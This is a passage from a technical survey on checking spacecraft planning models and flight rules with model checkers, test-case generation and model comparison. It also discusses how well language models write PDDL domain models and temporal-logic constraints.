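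Both kinds of search depend on the model's own facts. If the modeller forgot to make unstowing the arm delete `arm-stowed`, the line above still detects the violation because it checks for `arm-out`, but a line that checked for `(not (arm-stowed))` would miss it.

### Translating planning models for model checkers

Cesta and colleagues trace this work back to 1998, when Penix, Pecheur and Havelund tried three model checkers on simple models for HSTS, the Remote Agent's planner. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund then translated HSTS models for UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time. They could check whether two facts ever hold together, or whether the system can ever reach a state where a given fact holds. Cesta and colleagues describe this as a preliminary step that nobody had fully explored.

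In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues built a translator that converts models for Aspen, a planning system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, into input for Spin, a widely used model checker. They demonstrate it on a small model of a rover that drills a hole, stores the results in a buffer, sends them to a spacecraft (the "uplink") and charges its battery. To get a plan, they have Spin check the claim that no run ends in an uplink. If a run does, Spin prints it as a counterexample, and that run is the plan.

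| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rover complete an uplink? | Yes, before it has drilled anything | The uplink did not require a full buffer |
| The same, after the modellers add that condition | No | The battery cannot supply enough power |
| The same, after they enlarge the battery | Yes: drill, charge, uplink | The plan is acceptable |
| Can it complete an uplink without drilling first? | No | The rule holds |

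The battery starts with 75 units and gains 25 from charging. Drilling takes 70 and the uplink 30, which leaves 0, but the model requires at least 10. Havelund and colleagues therefore raised the starting charge to 85 and the capacity from 100 to 110. This does no harm in an invented example, but on a real rover an engineer would have to say whether the battery holds 110 units. If it doesn't, the original model correctly allowed no plan.

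They then turned to the planning model for NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, which had well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that two activities might use the onboard data recorder at once, one reading while the other was writing. Spin explored 2.5 billion states and found no such conflict. The search took 2.6 days on one processor or eight hours on eight. By comparison, Havelund and colleagues wrote that people usually inspected about 100 plans by hand.

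Even so, the search was incomplete. Spin saved memory by storing a compressed mark for each state, so it can skip a new state whose mark matches an earlier one. Havelund and colleagues write of verifying the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but they don't estimate that probability or say what share of the states Spin covered.

The translation also left out durations and real numbers. The order of events was enough to check the recorder rule, but not the satellite's limit of 19 minutes' continuous use of its Hyperion instrument. Leaving out time can also produce false alarms, because a search may report an order of events that the actual durations would prevent. Parts of the original model called C++ functions, such as one that calculates the power needed for a hole of a given depth. The user had to rewrite these by hand, which could also introduce errors.

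For Mars Express, Cesta and colleagues automated the translation of both the domain model and the plans into input for two model checkers. The translation took minutes, and they say it can take weeks or months by hand. They found the serious error they report by checking plans. A bug in the optimisation of MrSPOCK, the mission's planner, could make it break the rule on the spacing of maintenance windows. Searching the domain model could not have found this bug, because the spacing rule was in the solver's code. Their timing tests used plans covering one to ten days, while the real plans cover three months.

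Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri kept action durations in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*. They translate a model into a form of temporal logic with numerical variables and use a model checker to search for a run that satisfies the resulting formula. In their example, someone has to mend two fuses by the light of a match that burns for five units of time, and each repair takes two. Standard queries check whether an action can ever take place and whether two actions can ever overlap.

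These queries leave the starting state open, so a "no" means that the action can't take place from any starting state and its conditions must be wrong. A "yes" is weaker evidence that the conditions are right. Suppose the modeller typed 6 instead of 2 for the length of a repair, making it longer than the match burns. The query would still find the repair possible, because it could start with a match that is already lit and that no action ever puts out.

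Cimatti and colleagues proved that every action in every model from the 2014 planning competition could take place. But they concede that the method was not adequate for full-sized problems from that competition. No program can decide every formula in their logic, so a search may end without an answer.

### Deriving test cases from a rule

Raimondi and colleagues turned each flight rule into a few test cases, then turned the test cases into goals for EUROPA, the NASA planner for which the rover model was written. This avoided any translation for a model checker.

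Their test cases are based on a measure that standards require for the most critical aviation software. For a decision such as "if a or b", the tests must show that each part can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this: one with only a true, one with only b true, and one with neither true. The version for temporal logic is called unique first cause (UFC) coverage. A fact is the unique first cause of a rule being satisfied if changing that fact alone would break the rule.

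The stowage rule is $\mathbf{G}(\neg m \vee s)$, where $m$ means that the rover is moving and $s$ that its instruments are stowed. Two definitions produce the test cases. If the fact $a$ occurs in $\varphi$, then

$$\textit{ufc}(a,\ \varphi \vee \psi) = \textit{ufc}(a, \varphi) \wedge \neg\psi,$$

$$\textit{ufc}(a,\ \mathbf{G}\,\varphi) = \varphi\;\mathbf{U}\;(\textit{ufc}(a, \varphi) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\varphi).$$

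Under the "or" definition, one side must be true while the other is false. For $s$, this gives $s \wedge \neg(\neg m)$, which is $m \wedge s$, meaning the rover is moving and stowed. For $m$, it gives $\neg m \wedge \neg s$, meaning the rover is still and unstowed. The "always" definition also requires the rule to hold in every state up to that moment and afterwards.

The negative case, which breaks the rule, must satisfy the rule's negation, $\mathbf{F}(m \wedge \neg s)$. Both facts lead to the same test, in which the rover is moving and unstowed.

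| Rover | Instruments | Rule | Which single change would alter the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Stowed | Holds | Unstowing the instruments |
| Still | Unstowed | Holds | Starting to move |
| Moving | Unstowed | Broken | Stopping, or stowing the instruments |
| Still | Stowed | Holds | None |

The last row needs no test, because neither fact alone is decisive.

Raimondi and colleagues mistakenly swap the labels of the two positive cases, giving "still and unstowed" as the case for "stowed" and "moving and stowed" as the case for "moving". The table shows that if the rover is still and unstowed, stowing the instruments doesn't change whether the rule holds, so they are not the reason it holds. The three test states are the same either way, so the swap matters only when a test fails and someone looks for the cause in the wrong part of the model.

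A second slip could change a result. In both positive cases, the paper prints $\neg m \wedge s$ before the "until", but the definition gives $\neg m \vee s$. The printed version requires the rover to stay still and stowed until it reaches the test state. If a rover started with its instruments out, the printed test for "moving and stowed" would fail even if the rover could stow them and drive off safely.

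The rule against having three heaters on at once, written with "or", is $\mathbf{G}(\neg a \vee \neg b \vee \neg c)$. The definition produces one negative case, with all three heaters on, and three positive cases, each with two heaters on and one off. A model that wrongly forbids every pair would pass the negative case but fail all three positive ones, so the positive cases catch a mistake that a search for violations alone would miss.

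These tests come from the written rule, so they cover the stowage condition even if the model leaves it out.

### Turning test cases into goals

EUROPA works with timelines, so Raimondi and colleagues add a timeline for each part of the formula. The timeline for "moving" has a token called TRUE that starts and ends at the same times as the rover's "going" token, and a token called FALSE for the rest of the time. Another timeline, for "not moving", has the opposite values. Further timelines combine these with the ones for "stowed". For a formula $A\;\mathbf{U}\;B$, the goal requires $A$ to be true from time 0 and $B$ to become true before $A$ stops being true. The planner then searches for a plan as usual.

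What the result means depends on the case:

| Test case | If the planner finds a plan | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and stowed | The model allows safe travel | The model may forbid travel, or stowing |
| Still and unstowed | The model allows the instruments out | The rule may hold only because they never come out |
| Moving and unstowed | The plan is a counterexample | The model allows no violation, if the search was complete |

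In the trial, the planner found plans for both positive cases, each in under 30 seconds. On the negative case, it ran out of alternatives after about ten minutes without finding a plan, as Raimondi and colleagues had hoped.

That failure is weak evidence unless the planner searches thoroughly. Havelund and colleagues point out that Aspen explores only a small part of the possibilities in order to find a good plan quickly, so a plan may exist even when Aspen returns none. A team could use such a planner to find violations but not to rule them out. EUROPA also plans for a limited period, so its failure to find a violation doesn't rule out one in a longer plan.

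A finite plan can show that a rule is broken, since nothing that happens later can undo the violation, but it can't show that the rule always holds, because the rover might drive with its instruments out as soon as the plan ends. Raimondi and colleagues therefore distinguish strong evidence from weak evidence, and a passing positive case is only weak evidence for a rule that begins with "always".

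They also write that the extra timelines cannot introduce bugs into the original model. This is true, but an error in the added code can still invalidate the test. The code they print declares a token "FLASE" and then refers to "FALSE", which would probably stop a planner from loading it. A less obvious mistake might make every plan impossible, and the negative case would then pass for the wrong reason. Running the positive cases with the same timelines helps guard against this, because they would then fail.

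Raimondi and colleagues had no method for rules with one temporal operator inside another, such as "whenever the rover takes a sample, it eventually sends the data", although none of the rules they analysed had this form. In 2007, the year before the Earth Observing-1 study, they called their rover model more complex than the largest examples anyone had analysed by translation.

### Counterexamples that no planner would return

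A model checker looks for any run that breaks the rule, whether or not the run reaches the planner's goal. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, object that many of these runs are not plans. A planner discards any sequence of actions that doesn't reach its goal, so the spacecraft will never execute a violation found in such a sequence.

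Shrinah and Eder take one example from an earlier study that also used Spin, *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*. The planner had to schedule five activities that each produced a block of data. The buffer could hold four blocks, and two other activities could empty it. Spin reported a run in which both emptying activities came first, when the buffer was already empty. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, and the fifth never took place. Shrinah and Eder argue that no sound planner would return this as a plan, because the goal was five data-producing activities and the run has four. They are right if all five are compulsory, but if the planner may drop activities that don't fit, the run could be a real, though wasteful, plan.

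The Mars Express work has a similar case. Cesta and colleagues don't report whether their translated model obeys the rule that science must lead to communication. In the part they print, the spacecraft can turn to Earth after an observation and stay pointed there forever without transmitting. A model checker working from that part alone would report a violation. MrSPOCK searches for plans that maximise the data sent to Earth, so it is unlikely to produce such a plan.

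Such counterexamples cost time, and Shrinah and Eder worry more about what the modeller does next. Their main example is a competition model in which a diver photographs an underwater cave. Each swim and each photograph uses up one tank of oxygen, and the diver can leave tanks at places along the way. The rule is that the diver must never be inside the cave with no full tank in hand or at that location. They ran four searches, with more conditions each time:

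| The sequence must | Result |
|---|---|
| Break the rule | The diver takes one tank, swims in and is stranded |
| Also include the photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and is stranded |
| Also include a return to the surface | The diver completes the job with four tanks, then goes back in and is stranded |
| Break the rule before completing the job | No such sequence exists |

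The model correctly allows the first of these runs, since real divers can run out of air. A modeller might try to remove it by requiring the diver to carry a spare tank on every swim, but that would also forbid sensible plans in which a full tank is waiting at the other end.

Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to make the goal part of the search. Let $r$ be the condition that must always hold and $g$ the planner's goal. The model checker receives the claim

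$$\neg(\mathbf{F}\,\neg r \wedge \mathbf{F}\,g),$$

which means that no run both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. They also change the model so that no action is possible once $g$ is true, because a planner stops there. Any counterexample then breaks the rule on the way to the goal. A planner can do the same search if it receives the original goal together with a constraint, in PDDL3, that the plan must break the rule.

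Havelund and colleagues had already warned that many runs in a planning model achieve nothing useful, and had advised limiting any check on all runs to those that achieve "some meaningful goal". Shrinah and Eder turned this advice into a general method and proved properties of it.

They count a counterexample as valid only if no part of it would reach the goal by itself, so that it has no needless actions for a planner to drop. The flawed rover model illustrates the effects of this definition. The rover starts at A in every row.

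| Arm at the start | Goal | Sequence that breaks the rule | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed | Rock sampled and rover at B | unstow, drive | No, the rock is not sampled |
| Stowed | Rock sampled and rover at B | unstow, sample, drive | Yes |
| Stowed | Rover at B | unstow, drive | No, "drive" is enough |
| Stowed | Rock sampled | unstow, sample, drive | No, the planner stops after "sample" |
| Out | Rover at B | drive | Yes |

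The same missing precondition produces a valid counterexample for some starting states and goals but not for others. A team that verified the model only for a rover with a stowed arm and the goal of reaching B would find no valid counterexample, even though the next day's goal could include a rock. Shrinah and Eder accept this limitation. Their method verifies one problem at a time, and they suggest repeating it for every goal when the list of goals is short.

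Their procedure also doesn't quite match their definition. It stops runs at the goal but doesn't remove needless actions before the goal. For a rover that only has to reach B, it would still report "unstow, drive". This may be an advantage, since many planners return plans with needless actions.

How much the objection matters depends on how settled the goals are. For a machine that repeats one task, a violation in a sequence that doesn't reach the goal is a distraction. The Remote Agent's managers changed its goals two months before the flight, and on a mission like that, the counterexample "unstow, drive" is useful whatever the current goal is, because it shows which condition is missing. An unconstrained search is also more informative when it finds no violation, because the rule then holds for every goal from that starting state. It makes sense to run the unconstrained search first and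 add the goal only if the counterexamples look irrelevant.

Shrinah and Eder measured how adding the goal affected the search on artificial models with about a million states. When a violation was on the way to the goal, their method explored more states than an unconstrained search, because it had to continue from the violation to the goal. When the model had no violation, Spin explored fewer states with the goal than without it, because it could stop each run at the goal. With a planner in place of Spin, this reduction disappeared once the goal was more than three steps away, because the added constraint made the model more complicated.

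They make a separate objection to Raimondi and colleagues' test cases. A plan in which the rover moves with its instruments stowed exercises the rule and shows that the model allows such a move, but plans for the mission's real goals may never include one.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

D-VAL, a tool by Shrinah and colleagues, compares two PDDL models. It is meant for cases where the team already has a model it trusts. A modeller may have rewritten that model to make the planner faster, or a program may have learned a new model from plans that the old one produced.

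D-VAL checks whether two models are functionally equivalent. Two models are functionally equivalent if, after a consistent renaming of the facts, they have the same reachable pairs of states for any collection of objects. A pair is reachable if some sequence of actions leads from the first state to the second. Functionally equivalent models can solve the same problems.

D-VAL compares the two models without listing their states. It first uses a planner to find redundant actions, which a series of other actions could replace, and removes them. It then uses a constraint solver to look for a renaming that matches the remaining actions of one model with those of the other. In one trial, the second model was a transport problem that its author had disguised with words such as "craves", "fears" and "succumb". D-VAL matched it to the plain version and worked out what each word stood for.

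Shrinah and colleagues ran 75 comparisons, each between one of 13 competition models and an altered copy. In three cases, D-VAL's result surprised them but was correct. In one, they deleted an action from a model of a hiking trip and expected the copy to be weaker. The action drives a tent and a passenger together, but D-VAL found the two models equivalent because three separate drives have the same effect.

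In 15 of the 75 comparisons, D-VAL ended quickly but without a verdict. All 15 involved models in which two or more actions have similar effects, such as a lift going up and a lift going down. For such models, D-VAL can sometimes prove that two versions are equivalent but can never prove that they differ. If a team damaged one of these models while rewriting it, they would get "no conclusive verdict" instead of a warning.

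D-VAL covers only basic PDDL, without durations or numbers, and the two models must have the same number of facts of each kind. Some common ways of speeding up a model add new facts, so D-VAL can't check the resulting models. It also couldn't check most of the spacecraft models discussed so far, because they depend on time.

For flight rules, the bigger limitation is the definition itself, which covers only where the actions can lead, not the route. Suppose we give the repaired rover model an extra action for driving with the arm out. The new model is equivalent to the old one by this definition, because a rover with its arm out could already stow it, drive to B and unstow it. But the new model allows a plan that breaks the stowage rule, and the old one does not. A team that has shown a rewritten model to be equivalent to a trusted one therefore still has to search the rewritten model for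 violations of each rule.

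## Language models as authors of planning models and constraints

In most of the work described so far, people wrote the domain models and constraints. Researchers now use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write domain models from English descriptions and to translate English rules into temporal logic formulas. The drafts can contain any of the errors that human modellers make, and often only programs check the drafts.

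### From a description to a domain model

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, describe LLM-DMGR, a system that writes PDDL domain models. Its input is a short English description of the domain and one example problem. The description names each action, lists the types of object involved and describes what the action changes, but it does not spell out the preconditions and effects. The system then works in six steps:

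1. **Extraction.** A parser picks out relations in the English, such as "robot at room", and adds dictionary definitions of the nouns and verbs.
2. **Draft.** The language model writes one action at a time and reuses the facts it defined for earlier actions.
3. **Syntax check.** An ordinary program checks the format of each action and rejects, for example, an object type that the model never declared.
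4. **Consistency check.** A language model looks for problems such as two names, `tile-clear` and `tile-free`, for the same fact. The author model gets up to three attempts at each action.
5. **Trial planning.** The language model translates the example problem into PDDL, and two planners try to solve it. If either finds a plan, the system stops.
6. **Feedback and repair.** If neither does, two language models interpret the planners' reports and compare their suggestions, and a third combines them. The author model then rewrites the actions. The system makes at most three full passes.

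An expert can contribute only at the start, by writing the description. Nobody with domain knowledge reads the finished model or its plans. For the experiments, a language model produced the descriptions by translating existing PDDL models into English, and people checked the translations. The descriptions therefore matched the expected answers closely, and an engineer's own description would probably leave more out.

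Liu and colleagues tested LLM-DMGR on ten domains from planning competitions, with ten new problems for each. Planners solved 95 percent of the problems with planning models written by DeepSeek-v4-flash and 93 percent with those written by GPT-5-mini. When the language models wrote a single draft without feedback, planners solved 53 percent with DeepSeek's drafts and 71 percent with GPT-5-mini's. In Barman, the hardest domain, LLM-DMGR reached 47 percent with DeepSeek and 33 percent with GPT-5-mini, while every other method scored zero.

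### Why finding a plan says little about the model

Suppose LLM-DMGR writes the rover model but omits the condition that the arm must be stowed before driving. The planner finds the plan "unstow, sample, drive", so the trial succeeds and the system stops. If the language model instead includes that condition but omits "arm stowed" from the effects of stowing, the planner finds no plan and the system starts repairing the model.

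This happens because removing a precondition never invalidates a plan. Let $M$ be a model and $M'$ the same model with one precondition missing. Then

$$\text{plans}(M) \subseteq \text{plans}(M').$$

A missing precondition can only make a problem easier to solve, so trial planning detects planning models that are too restrictive but not those that are too permissive. It can also make a planning model worse, because a language model can make a failed trial succeed by deleting a correct precondition.

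The 95 and 93 percent figures have the same weakness, since they measure how many problems planners solved under the generated models. Liu and colleagues also measured what share of a reference model's preconditions and effects each generated model contained. The averages were 97 percent or higher. In Miconic, a lift domain, the models from DeepSeek contained 93 percent of the preconditions, yet planners solved every problem. Some of the missing preconditions may have been redundant, but the solving rate can't settle that. The share measure detects only omissions, so a model with an extra, wrong precondition could still score 100 percent.

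### Exchanging plans with a reference model

Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use a measure that can detect both kinds of error. They take a set of plans $P$ from a reference model and a set $P'$ from the generated model, and use VAL to test each set against the other model. If $V$ and $V'$ are all the valid plans of the reference and generated models, the score for one problem is

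$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|P \cap V'|}{|P|} + \frac{|P' \cap V|}{|P'|}\right).$$

The first fraction falls when the generated model forbids good plans, and the second falls when it allows bad ones. If the generated model has no plans, the second fraction counts as zero.

For the rover, take every plan of up to four actions. The repaired model, which serves as the reference, has one: "unstow, sample, stow, drive". The flawed model allows that plan and three others:

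- unstow, sample, drive
- unstow, sample, sample, drive
- unstow, sample, drive, stow

The one reference plan works in the flawed model, so the first fraction is 1. Only one of the flawed model's four plans works in the reference, so the second fraction is 1/4. The score is 62.5 percent, and the low second fraction means the flawed model is too permissive.

Oswald and colleagues tested three language models on eight domains, including some they invented so that no language model could have seen them in training. GPT-5-mini with feedback had the best average, 72 percent, compared with 54 percent without feedback. No method using GPT-5-mini achieved a perfect score in more than 35 of its 160 runs. LLM-DMGR scored much higher, 93 percent, with the same language model, but its domains and feedback differed as well as its measure, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

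The feedback came from the reference model, which a team working on a new spacecraft would not have. One type of feedback was landmarks. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan. An engineer could supply some landmarks directly. For example, if a rover starts with its arm stowed, every plan to sample a rock must include unstowing the arm.

### Running the plans somewhere else

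Another way to detect bad plans is to execute them in a simulator that the language model has not seen. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues do this with a system that writes both the domain file and the problem file. Unlike LLM-DMGR, the system has no fixed order of steps, and the language model chooses whether to edit a file, check its syntax, run a planner or have the plan reviewed.

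A second language model reviews the plan. It receives the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, so that it judges whether the actions make sense rather than how the files look. In one test domain, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. If the planner returns a plan that takes a ring from underneath another, the reviewer can flag the move even though the PDDL allows it.

The simulators accepted 89.6 percent of the plans for 106 problems in four domains. The rate was at most 45.3 percent for earlier methods of generating PDDL, which Laule and colleagues adapted for the comparison, and at most 74.5 percent for language models that wrote plans directly. Simulator acceptance is better evidence than a solving rate because each simulator has its own rules and would reject a plan in which a rover drove with its arm out. But the simulators test only one plan per problem, so an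 error that this plan does not trigger goes undetected.

The table compares these measures on the flawed rover model, with the repaired model as the reference.

| Measure | Result for the flawed model |
|---|---|
| Correct syntax | Pass |
| A planner finds a plan | Pass |
| Share of the reference's preconditions | 5 of 6 |
| Exchange of plans with the reference | 62.5 percent |
| Shortest plan run in an accurate simulator | Fails at "drive" |
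| An engineer reads the shortest plan | Depends on whether the engineer notices the arm |

### Problem files and goals

Even when the domain model is correct, the problem file can describe the wrong initial state or goal. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had language models write problem files for existing domain models. Their system accepted a file if a planner solved it, VAL confirmed the plan and a language model acting as critic rated the file as faithful to the English description.

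For simple domains, a program could test whether the accepted file meant the same as a reference file. GPT-5.5's files did in 93 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark and on whether the prompt included an example. Claude Opus 4.7's files always did after repair. In domains with numbers or durations, the system accepted 98 percent of GPT-5.5's files when the prompt had no example, but only 7 percent matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93 and 25 percent.

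Those low percentages may understate how many were correct. The comparison allowed different object names but otherwise required the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimise, so a harmless extra fact counted as a mismatch. The results still show that acceptance is a different test from agreement with a reference, and the gap between the two was widest for the features that spacecraft models need most.

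Repair could also make a file worse. In one set of experiments with the older GPT-4.1 mini, feedback raised the acceptance rate from 40 to 42 percent, but the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67 to 57 percent.

Rosa and colleagues read 24 files themselves to check the critic, and its verdict matched theirs on 13. It accepted three of the seven files they judged unfaithful and rejected eight of the 17 they judged faithful. The critic's prompt instructed it to accept by default if the parser, planner and validator had all succeeded, so its verdict depended partly on the checks it was meant to supplement.

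Translating only the goal is easier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by staff at Filuta AI, a company that uses planning to test video games. The models translated 92 to 96 percent of the goals correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest.

Half of these goals were impossible to express in the given domain model, and the correct response was to say so. In early trials, the language models often produced a goal anyway, but they did so less often once the prompt listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. Similarly, if a rover's domain model had no facts about the arm and someone asked for a plan that ended with the arm stowed, a language model might substitute another goal instead of reporting that the domain model needed a new fact.

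### From a requirement to a formula

AeroReq2LTL translates English requirements for satellite software into linear temporal logic (LTL). In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate its steps on a navigation rule. Under this rule, the computer must immediately start switching to the star tracker if the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, has been unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode.

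First, a program extracts the requirement and the table of the software's variables from the same document. The system then uses a dictionary to replace English phrases with variables:

| English | Variable |
|---|---|
| In inertial navigation mode | `subMode = INM` |
| BeiDou signal unavailable | `flagBD = FALSE` |
| For more than 12.8 seconds | `deTCount > 12.8` |
| Switch to the star tracker | `flagSTS = TRUE` |

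The language model rewrites the requirement in a template with slots for the mode, condition, timing and response, much like a FRET sentence. Fixed rules then convert the template into a formula, so the language model never writes any LTL itself:

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl((\textit{subMode}=\textit{INM} \wedge \textit{flagBD}=\textit{FALSE} \wedge \textit{deTCount}>12.8) \rightarrow \textit{flagSTS}=\textit{TRUE}\bigr).$$

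An older tool, NL2SPEC, turned the same requirement into a formula of the form $\mathbf{G}((a \wedge b) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,c)$. The formula omits the 12.8 seconds, so it allows the switch at any later time.

Before the trial, engineers corrected the dictionary, which had to distinguish variables with names as similar as `flagSP` and `flagSPS`. They can also inspect and correct the template and the formula during normal use, but nobody did so in the scored runs.

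In such a review of the navigation formula, an engineer has to say what the star tracker's flag means. The formula requires the flag to be true in the same control cycle in which the conditions hold. If the software sets the flag only once the star tracker is running, and that takes one more cycle, the formula will be violated even though the computer started the switch on time.

Dictionary entries need the same care because one wrong entry affects every rule that uses it. One requirement includes the condition that the satellite's rotation has stayed slow for 44.8 seconds. The paper's text translates this as a counter being above 44.8, but a figure in the same paper shows it as the counter being at or below 44.8, which would be true from the start. This error may exist only in the paper.

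### "Unless" and "until"

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. Without examples, the model wrote a correct formula for only 49. It identified 98.5 percent of the individual facts, so most of its mistakes were in how it combined them.

One requirement concerns a spacecraft that calculates its orientation from two navigation modules. In this dual mode, it has to use a weighted average of the two angles, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Let $d$ mean dual mode, $w$ that the spacecraft uses the weighted average, $s$ single-module mode and $g$ that GPS is back. GPT-4o's formula and the experts' reference were, respectively,

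$$\mathbf{G}\bigl((d \wedge \neg s \wedge \neg g) \rightarrow w\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{G}\bigl(d \rightarrow (w\;\mathbf{U}\;(s \vee g))\bigr).$$

GPT-4o treated "unless" as "and not", while the experts treated it as "until". Every run that satisfies the reference also satisfies GPT-4o's formula, but the reverse is not true. Two runs separate them:

| Run | GPT-4o | Reference |
|---|---|---|
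| Dual mode ends one step before single-module mode begins, and the averaging stops in between | Accept | Reject |
| Dual mode and the averaging continue to the end, and neither exception ever occurs | Accept | Reject |

The experts wanted "until" because the averaging should continue until something replaces it, as the first run shows. In the second run, the spacecraft does nothing wrong, but the reference rejects the run because the ordinary "until" requires one of the exceptions to occur at some point. The weaker "until", which lets the averaging continue forever, would reject the first run and accept the second. The scoring standard seems to contain the familiar mistake about "until", so a language model that chose the weaker form could lose the point for a better answer.

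### Aerospace results

Both studies compared prompting a language model directly with using a system that divides the work into steps. In the 2025 system, Req2LTL, the language model builds a tree of modes, conditions and facts, and fixed rules convert the tree into LTL. Engineers can review the tree as a diagram, but the researchers switched this option off for the scored runs.

| Method | 112 requirements, December 2025 | 76 requirements, April 2026 |
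|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, plain request | 39 (35%) | 15 (20%) |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 49 (44%) | 27 (36%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 in the full system | 97 (87%) | 64 (84%) |
| GPT-4o in the full system | 99 (88%) | 67 (88%) |

The best figure in each study is 88 percent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024, and neither study tested a later model, so a current model would probably do better, at least on a plain request.

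In the 2026 study, removing the dictionary reduced the number of correct formulas from 67 to 53, and removing the templates reduced it to 41. Three statements described nothing a program could check, but the full system with GPT-4o still produced a formula for each. Someone who looked only at the output would not know that these three formulas matched no real requirement.

The 2025 study left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because ordinary LTL cannot express them. Many flight rules have such limits. AeroReq2LTL handled the 12.8 seconds only because the software already had a timer variable for it. Neither result shows how well a language model would translate the amplifier's 300-second warm-up in a system without a timer.

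Mission documents pose a different difficulty because they are long. In *A Pilot Benchmark for NL-to-FOL Translation in Planetary Exploration*, Moore, Saha and Farooque (2026) translated 11 passages from NASA mission documents, averaging 258 words each, into first-order logic by hand. They then gave the passages to five small language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. The models left out events, contradicted the order of events and invented facts. One mentioned the Hubble telescope, which was not in the passage.

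The study reports no accuracy score, and its limit of 500 tokens per answer may have cut some formulas short. The passages mostly describe past events, such as the launch of the Spirit rover in 2003. The study therefore shows that small models struggle with long texts, but it provides little evidence of how well current models would translate flight rules.

### Problems with the benchmarks

Scores on other benchmarks can be much higher, partly because their sentences are short and simple. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, write formulas for a set of robot commands after seeing five examples. On average, 86 percent of the formulas were correct, and this rose to 93 percent after the researchers removed ambiguous commands.

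One such command told a robot to go first to one place and then to another. The benchmark's answer allowed the robot to visit the second place early, as in the kitchen and office example, but a reader could reasonably think that "first" rules this out. Many of the apparent errors were disagreements about what the English meant. In another benchmark, 76 percent of the test items also appeared in the training set, so a method that learned from that set could score well by memorizing it.

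English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, point out that many benchmarks supply the facts in advance, so a system only has to arrange them into a formula. In practice, it must also work out which facts the text refers to, such as that "long chair" means the `bench` in a warehouse model. Existing systems struggled when they tested this step separately. Their benchmark also includes runs that should satisfy or break each formula, so evaluators can credit a formula for its behaviour even if it looks different from the reference.

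Correct syntax no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text generator with a small classifier that runs on a robot's own computer. The classifier answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether it forbids a place and which one, and a program assembles the answers into a formula that is always valid LTL. But if the instruction needs a pattern that the questions do not cover, the formula will be wrong.

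### One author for the model and its constraints

When one language model writes both the domain model and the constraints, the constraints can still catch a slip, such as forgetting the condition that the arm must be stowed, as they can for a human modeller.

A misreading, by contrast, can affect both the action and the constraint. In the amplifier rule, "300 seconds before" means at least 300 seconds before. A language model that takes it literally could write an action that switches the modulator on exactly 300 seconds after the amplifier, and a constraint that requires the same delay. Every plan would satisfy the constraint, but the planner would never use an amplifier that had been on since the day before. If the description omits a rule, both drafts probably will too.

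One remedy, which NEUROSTAR applies to formulas, is to have different language models write separate drafts and compare them. Saha and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 write two drafts each. A program then finds short runs that some drafts accept and others reject. For the "unless" rule, one such run would be the one where the averaging stops between the two modes. A language model judges whether the English rule allows that run, and the models that wrote the drafts revise them. This continues until enough drafts agree or the system reaches its limit.

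On the unambiguous robot commands, this raised accuracy from an average of 93.4 percent for single drafts to 96.4 percent. On a set of artificial sentences, accuracy rose from 97.4 to 100 percent. The gains are modest, and may come partly from the extra rounds of revision rather than from having different authors.

The drafts are also less independent than they seem, because Kimi K2.5 writes two of the four and is also the judge. If all four agree from the start, the system stops, even if they share a mistake. Saha and colleagues accept this because, in their tests, unanimous drafts were much more often right than wrong.

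They also tried the system on 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, averaging 273 words each. All four initial drafts had the same meaning for only a quarter of these sections, compared with 87 percent of the robot commands. Such disagreement is useful because it shows an expert which rules to read first. But every draft drew on the same list of 352 facts, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written. If that list lacked a fact, no draft could express a rule about it, and comparing the drafts would not reveal the gap.

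There were no reference formulas for these laws, so for each final formula, people judged whether one short run it rejected broke the law. In 89 of 106 cases, they said it did. This test does little to catch formulas that are too permissive. If a law forbids five things and the formula forbids only one of them, the rejected run is still illegal, so the formula passes.

Another remedy is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the original sentence. This can expose a wrong number or a missing condition, but the English can hide a mistaken "until", as in the camera rule. Back-translation is also a weak check if the translator has seen the original sentence, because it can repeat that sentence instead of translating the formula. PDDLCoder's reviewer avoids a similar problem because it never sees the PDDL.

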